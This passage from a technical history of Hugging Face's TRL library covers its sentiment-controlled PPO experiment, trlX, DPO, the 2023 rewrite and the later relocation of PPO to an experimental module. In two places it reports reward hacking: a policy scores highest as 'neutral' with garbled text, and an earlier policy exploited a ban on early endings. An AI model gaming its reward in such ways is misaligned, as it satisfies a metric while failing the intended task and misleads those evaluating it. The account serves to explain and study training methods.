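The second PPO notebook trains one model to write negative, neutral or positive reviews on request. Von Werra put the string "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" in front of the query and made the reward depend on it. According to *GPT2-IMDB-ctrl*, the published model's description, training took 200 steps of 256 responses, or 51,200 in all, twice as many as for the first model. The description includes these examples, shortened here, with the reward in brackets:

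| Query | [negative] | [neutral] | [positive] |
|---|---|---|---|
| I watched this movie when | it was released and was awful. (3.13) | it was released and it was the first movie I (−1.35) | I was younger it was wonderful. (4.23) |
| This 1970 hit film has | little resonance. This movie is bad (4.24) | a bit of Rocket power.783287. (0.85) | the best formula for comedy (4.21) |

The rewards fit the following rule. For "[positive]", the reward is the positive logit, as in the first experiment. For "[negative]", the sign is reversed, so a bad review gets a high reward. For "[neutral]", the reward is highest when the logit is near zero. The neutral reward must also include a positive constant, because the negative of the logit's absolute value is never above zero and so could not reach 0.85.

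The policy clearly learned to distinguish "[negative]" from "[positive]". Neutral reviews were harder, at least in the published examples. IMDB has no neutral label, so the classifier had learned only to separate praise from criticism. A text can score near zero because it is balanced, or because it contains nothing the classifier recognises as praise or criticism. The garbled phrase about "Rocket power" earned the highest neutral reward of the three examples, well above the ordinary sentence about when someone first saw a film. Only the KL penalty discouraged such text, and it did not prevent this example.

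### Later use of the film-review task

The task soon became a way to check that training code worked. In December 2020, a user who was updating TRL to work with a newer version of the transformers library asked how to test the update. Von Werra suggested watching the rewards on IMDB, since a run took only one to two hours. The documentation of trlX, another library for training language models with reinforcement learning, uses the same task to compare PPO with training directly on the labelled reviews and with ordinary training on only the positive reviews.

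Researchers also used film reviews to compare training methods. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or PPO. A classifier is useful in such a study because it provides an exact score, which human preferences do not. It can both generate the preferences and score the final models, so researchers can compare methods by the reward they reach at a given KL divergence.

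The appendix to the DPO paper, republished by HackerNoon as *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, describes a set-up close to von Werra's. The researchers first trained the language model on IMDB reviews for one epoch and used the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews as queries. They then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 queries and ranked them with a sentiment classifier. Each query yielded six pairs, for a total of 150,000 comparisons. One baseline, labelled "TRL", ran PPO with the library's own settings, while the researchers' own version of PPO used batches of 1,024.

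They replaced both models because, they said, the default models wrote low-quality text and the rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 instead of the smallest version, and a large classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

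## From a personal repository to a Hugging Face library, 2021 to 2026

Von Werra wrote TRL before he joined Hugging Face in August 2021. The company's staff were developing the code with him by January 2023, and the repository moved to the company's GitHub account in August 2023.

### The quiet years

The Org, a directory of company staff, gives August 2021 as von Werra's starting date. His career profile on Stackforce gives the same date and lists his earlier jobs. Von Werra, who had studied physics at ETH Zurich, left a data-science job at the Bern company Spoud in November 2019 and joined the Swiss insurer Die Mobiliar in May 2020 as a data scientist for language processing. If those dates are right, he published TRL between the two jobs, while he was lecturing on data science at the Bern University of Applied Sciences.

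His move to Hugging Face had little immediate effect on TRL. After version 0.0.3 in February 2021, piwheels lists no release until version 0.1.0 on 15 May 2022, and then none until 25 January 2023.

The numbering on GitHub also suggests a quiet project. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in one sequence. According to the notes for version 0.2.0, reproduced on NewReleases, Hugging Face engineer Younes Belkada's first pull request was number 52. By that release, the numbers had passed 100. Apart from von Werra and an automated account that updates dependencies, the notes list only one contributor whose first change was numbered below 45.

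### trlX, a larger library built from TRL

The most important early users of the code were at CarperAI, an open-source research group that developed trlX. In December 2022, von Werra and three co-authors, including trlX developers Louis Castricato and Alex Havrilla, wrote in Hugging Face's article on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that trlX "originated as a fork of TRL". A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people develop separately.

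Other evidence is less clear. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a trlX tutorial from early 2023, uses the weaker phrase "inspired by". GitHub does not mark trlX as a fork, according to the repository's Ecosyste.ms record, but it applies that mark only to copies made with its fork function, not to files copied into a new repository. CarperAI most likely started from TRL's code and rewrote much of it.

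CarperAI wanted to train models far larger than GPT-2. By December 2022 trlX could train models with 33 billion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 has. It also offered a second algorithm, implicit language Q-learning, which learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards and does not need the model to generate new ones.

TRL users generated and scored the responses themselves and passed them to `step`, while trlX users supplied a scoring function and ran the whole training loop with a single call. But the tutorial's first example again uses GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier as the reward.

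Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues presented the library in *trlX*, a paper at a language-processing conference in December 2023. By then the library supported models of 70 billion parameters and more, according to the paper's abstract. Development stopped soon afterwards, and in March 2025 the most recent code in the repository dated from 8 January 2024.

In the December 2022 article, TRL looked like the smaller project. Von Werra and his co-authors described it in one sentence, as a tool for training models "in the Hugging Face ecosystem with PPO", and gave no model size. They said new features were coming soon to trlX and to RL4LMs, another library, but announced nothing for TRL. The next version of TRL came out less than seven weeks later.

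### The rewrite in version 0.2.0

Version 0.2.0, released on 25 January 2023, was the first with contributions from several Hugging Face employees. Its timing was probably influenced by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released at the end of November 2022.

In that first pull request, Belkada removed nbdev, the tool that had generated the library from notebooks. The developers now worked directly in Python files, where several people can review and combine changes more easily. Edward Beeching added automated checks, von Werra set up new documentation, and Lewis Tunstall made it possible to upload a trained model to Hugging Face's public collection. Belkada also made these changes to the training code:

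- **Other decoder models.** A decoder model, such as GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it. Belkada extended the library to other models of this type.
- **Encoder-decoder models.** In models such as Google's T5, one part reads the whole query and another writes the response.
- **Several GPUs.** He connected TRL to accelerate, a Hugging Face library that runs the same PyTorch program on one or more GPUs.
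- **Slow convergence.** He fixed a problem with the value head that had made training converge slowly.

Von Werra reduced the memory needed for the reference model. TRL had always loaded two full copies of the language model, but their lower layers stay identical if training changes only the upper layers. A new function, `create_reference_model`, could let the two models share those lower layers.

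`AutoModelForCausalLMWithValueHead` replaced the 2020 class for GPT-2 with a value head, and a similar class covered encoder-decoder models. Much of the README stayed the same. The PyPI page for version 0.4.1, from March 2023, still has the prompt "This morning I went to the", the constant reward of 1.0 and the film-review example.

The short example on that page also mistakenly used the reference model, instead of the policy, to generate the response. This was harmless in a single step because the two models start out identical. But anyone who put the code in a loop would have trained the policy on text it had not generated, which breaks PPO's basic assumption. A contributor corrected the example in the next version.

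### New trainers and a new owner

Development sped up in 2023. piwheels lists 13 releases from 25 January to 2 August, compared with four in the nearly three years before. In March, according to its list of articles, Hugging Face published a guide to training a 20-billion-parameter model with RLHF on a consumer GPU with 24GB of memory.

Version 0.4.2, released on 7 June 2023, added training methods other than PPO to TRL. PyUp's *QLoRA RLHF, SFT Trainer and RewardTrainer* reproduces the release notes. `SFTTrainer` handles supervised fine-tuning, or training on good examples, which von Werra had done with a separate Hugging Face script in 2020. `RewardTrainer` fits a reward model to human comparisons, the half of OpenAI's method that he had left out. With both trainers added, users could carry out the whole RLHF procedure in one library. Belkada also added support for models whose weights take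 4 bits each, and the warning about negative KL.

Version 0.5.0 followed on 2 August. Its main addition was `DPOTrainer`, written by Kashif Rasul, according to the release notes on PyUp. TRL thus had a DPO trainer about two months after the method was published.

The same version also changed the KL penalty. Von Werra's code compared the policy and the reference model only on the token the policy had written, so the result could be positive or negative. Beeching added a calculation that uses both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. This gives the true KL divergence at each token, even if the text generator has altered the probabilities.

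All these changes went into lvwerra/trl, von Werra's personal repository. Each entry in Hugging Face's build log for TRL's documentation links to the code used to build the pages. The links point to lvwerra/trl on 8 August 2023 and to huggingface/trl on 9 August, so the repository changed owner between those two builds, about two years after von Werra joined the company.

Hugging Face seems not to have announced the transfer or given a reason for it. Its list of articles on TRL includes a guide to DPO from 8 August and one on training image generators from 29 September, but nothing about the transfer. The likely reasons are that company employees were already doing most of the work and that a repository owned by an organisation does not depend on one person's account.

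### How a new PPO trainer replaced the original

The original `PPOTrainer` remained in TRL for another 15 months. Its replacement, `PPOv2Trainer`, appeared in June 2024 as an experimental feature. According to NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3*, it was introduced because it was "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". Its developers followed *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study that reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts. This study is separate from the similarly titled 2023 reproduction that von Werra co-wrote.

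In version 0.12.0, released on 1 November 2024, Quentin Gallouédec removed the old trainer and gave its name, `PPOTrainer`, to the new one, according to the notes on NewReleases. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents the new trainer as it stood in July 2026.

| | Original trainer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | The user's program generates them | The trainer generates them from a dataset of queries |
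| Reward | Any number the user supplies | The score from a reward model |
| Prediction of later reward | A value head on the policy | A separate value model |
| Use | One call to `step` for each batch | One call for the whole run |

The new design is closer to the 2019 system, in which a reward model was part of the program. It is less convenient for experiments like von Werra's, which took the reward directly from a classifier. The objective is still the score minus the KL penalty.

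Hugging Face tested the new trainer on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model that had already learned from human-written summaries. PPO then trained it on one million responses, half as many as in OpenAI's 2019 runs. GPT-4o mini, another language model, judged the summaries, and the share it preferred rose from 33.0 to 64.7 per cent. This shows that training improved something beyond the reward model's score, but it does not establish what human readers would prefer.

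For the new trainer, Hugging Face now recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that does not finish with the end-of-text token. This replaces the ban on early endings, which von Werra's policy had learned to exploit. The policy can still choose the token, so its recorded probabilities stay correct, and the penalty discourages unfinished sentences.

### From a main method to an experimental one

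By mid-December 2025, TRL's developers had moved `PPOTrainer` out of the library's main trainers and into `trl.experimental.ppo`, along with trainers for several less common methods, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. The documentation for version 0.24.0, published in October, had listed it without any special mark. According to the README on GitHub, anything in the experimental part "may change or be removed in any release without notice".

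Hugging Face formalised this division in version 1.0, announced on 31 March 2026. The company promises that changes to the stable part will break users' programs only when the major version number changes. The stable trainers were those for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. PPO was not among them, although Hugging Face still counted it among the library's methods.

RLOO and GRPO are newer reinforcement-learning methods that do without a value head. The policy generates several responses to the same query, and each response's score is compared with the scores of the others. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO compares the first with the average of the other three, 0.33, and gives it an advantage of 0.67. Both methods avoid training a value model but require more responses for each query.

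The company explained the division by saying that it weighs how much people use a method against the work of maintaining it, and it did not single out PPO. Its account of the field suggests why PPO had become less central. With DPO, models could be trained on preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Later methods brought back sampling, but often replaced the learned reward model with automatic checks of mathematics or code.

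The stability promise mattered because other projects had built on TRL. Hugging Face named Unsloth and Axolotl, two training tools that had thousands of users between them and could break immediately if TRL renamed a setting. A third project, LLaMA-Factory, used TRL to run PPO. These projects also help explain the 3 million downloads a month, since installing a tool that depends on TRL normally downloads TRL too.

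PPO has since stayed in the experimental part, though Hugging Face promoted a trainer for distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) to the stable part in August 2026. By September the library had reached version 1.14, which Dirhoussi (2026) used in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* to spread GRPO training over separate machines.

The rewritten library kept its connection to the 2019 paper. The PPO page lists OpenAI's original code first among its references. According to Hugging Face's *Examples* for version 1.7.0, the general PPO script is for continuing text "with positive sentiment or physically descriptive language", the two style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues. The command for trying it out loads the data for the descriptive task but uses a dummy reward model, so it tests only whether the program runs. *Examples* no longer lists the film-review experiment.

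### The old code in later work

People kept using the original interface after its removal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a PPO example for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that imports `PPOTrainer` from the main package, although the current documentation no longer places it there. The example also keeps much of the 2020 configuration: four passes over each batch, a 20 per cent limit, λ of 0.95 and a KL target of 6.

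In November 2026, *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* described training a Mistral model with TRL's PPO and the value-head class from the 2023 rewrite. The researchers set an initial β of 0.5 and a KL target of 3. These settings belong to the original trainer, so they apparently used a release from before November 2024.

Their run was shorter than von Werra's, with at most 180 steps of four queries each. If they kept the default horizon of 10,000 and generated one response per query, each step could change β by no more than 0.008 per cent. Over the whole run, β could then rise only from 0.5 to about 0.507, so the penalty was effectively fixed even though the adaptive controller was switched on.

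### A citation dated 2020

The recommended citation for TRL still gives 2020 as the year, but its author list has grown. In March 2023 the list included von Werra, Belkada, Tunstall, Beeching, Tristan Thrush and Nathan Lambert. A later version on Ecosyste.ms added Shengyi Huang, and by August 2026 the README also included Rasul and Gallouédec, for a total of nine. The title also changed from "Transformer Reinforcement Learning" to "Transformers Reinforcement Learning".

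TRL's recommended citation gives the year as 2020, which is when the project started, but the year can mislead when read with the list of names. Von Werra published the 2020 version under his own name, and code from Belkada, Beeching, Tunstall and Thrush first appears in the release notes for version 0.2.0. The citation also covers later additions, so a researcher who uses it for TRL's DPO trainer will cite software dated 2020 for a method that appeared in 2023.
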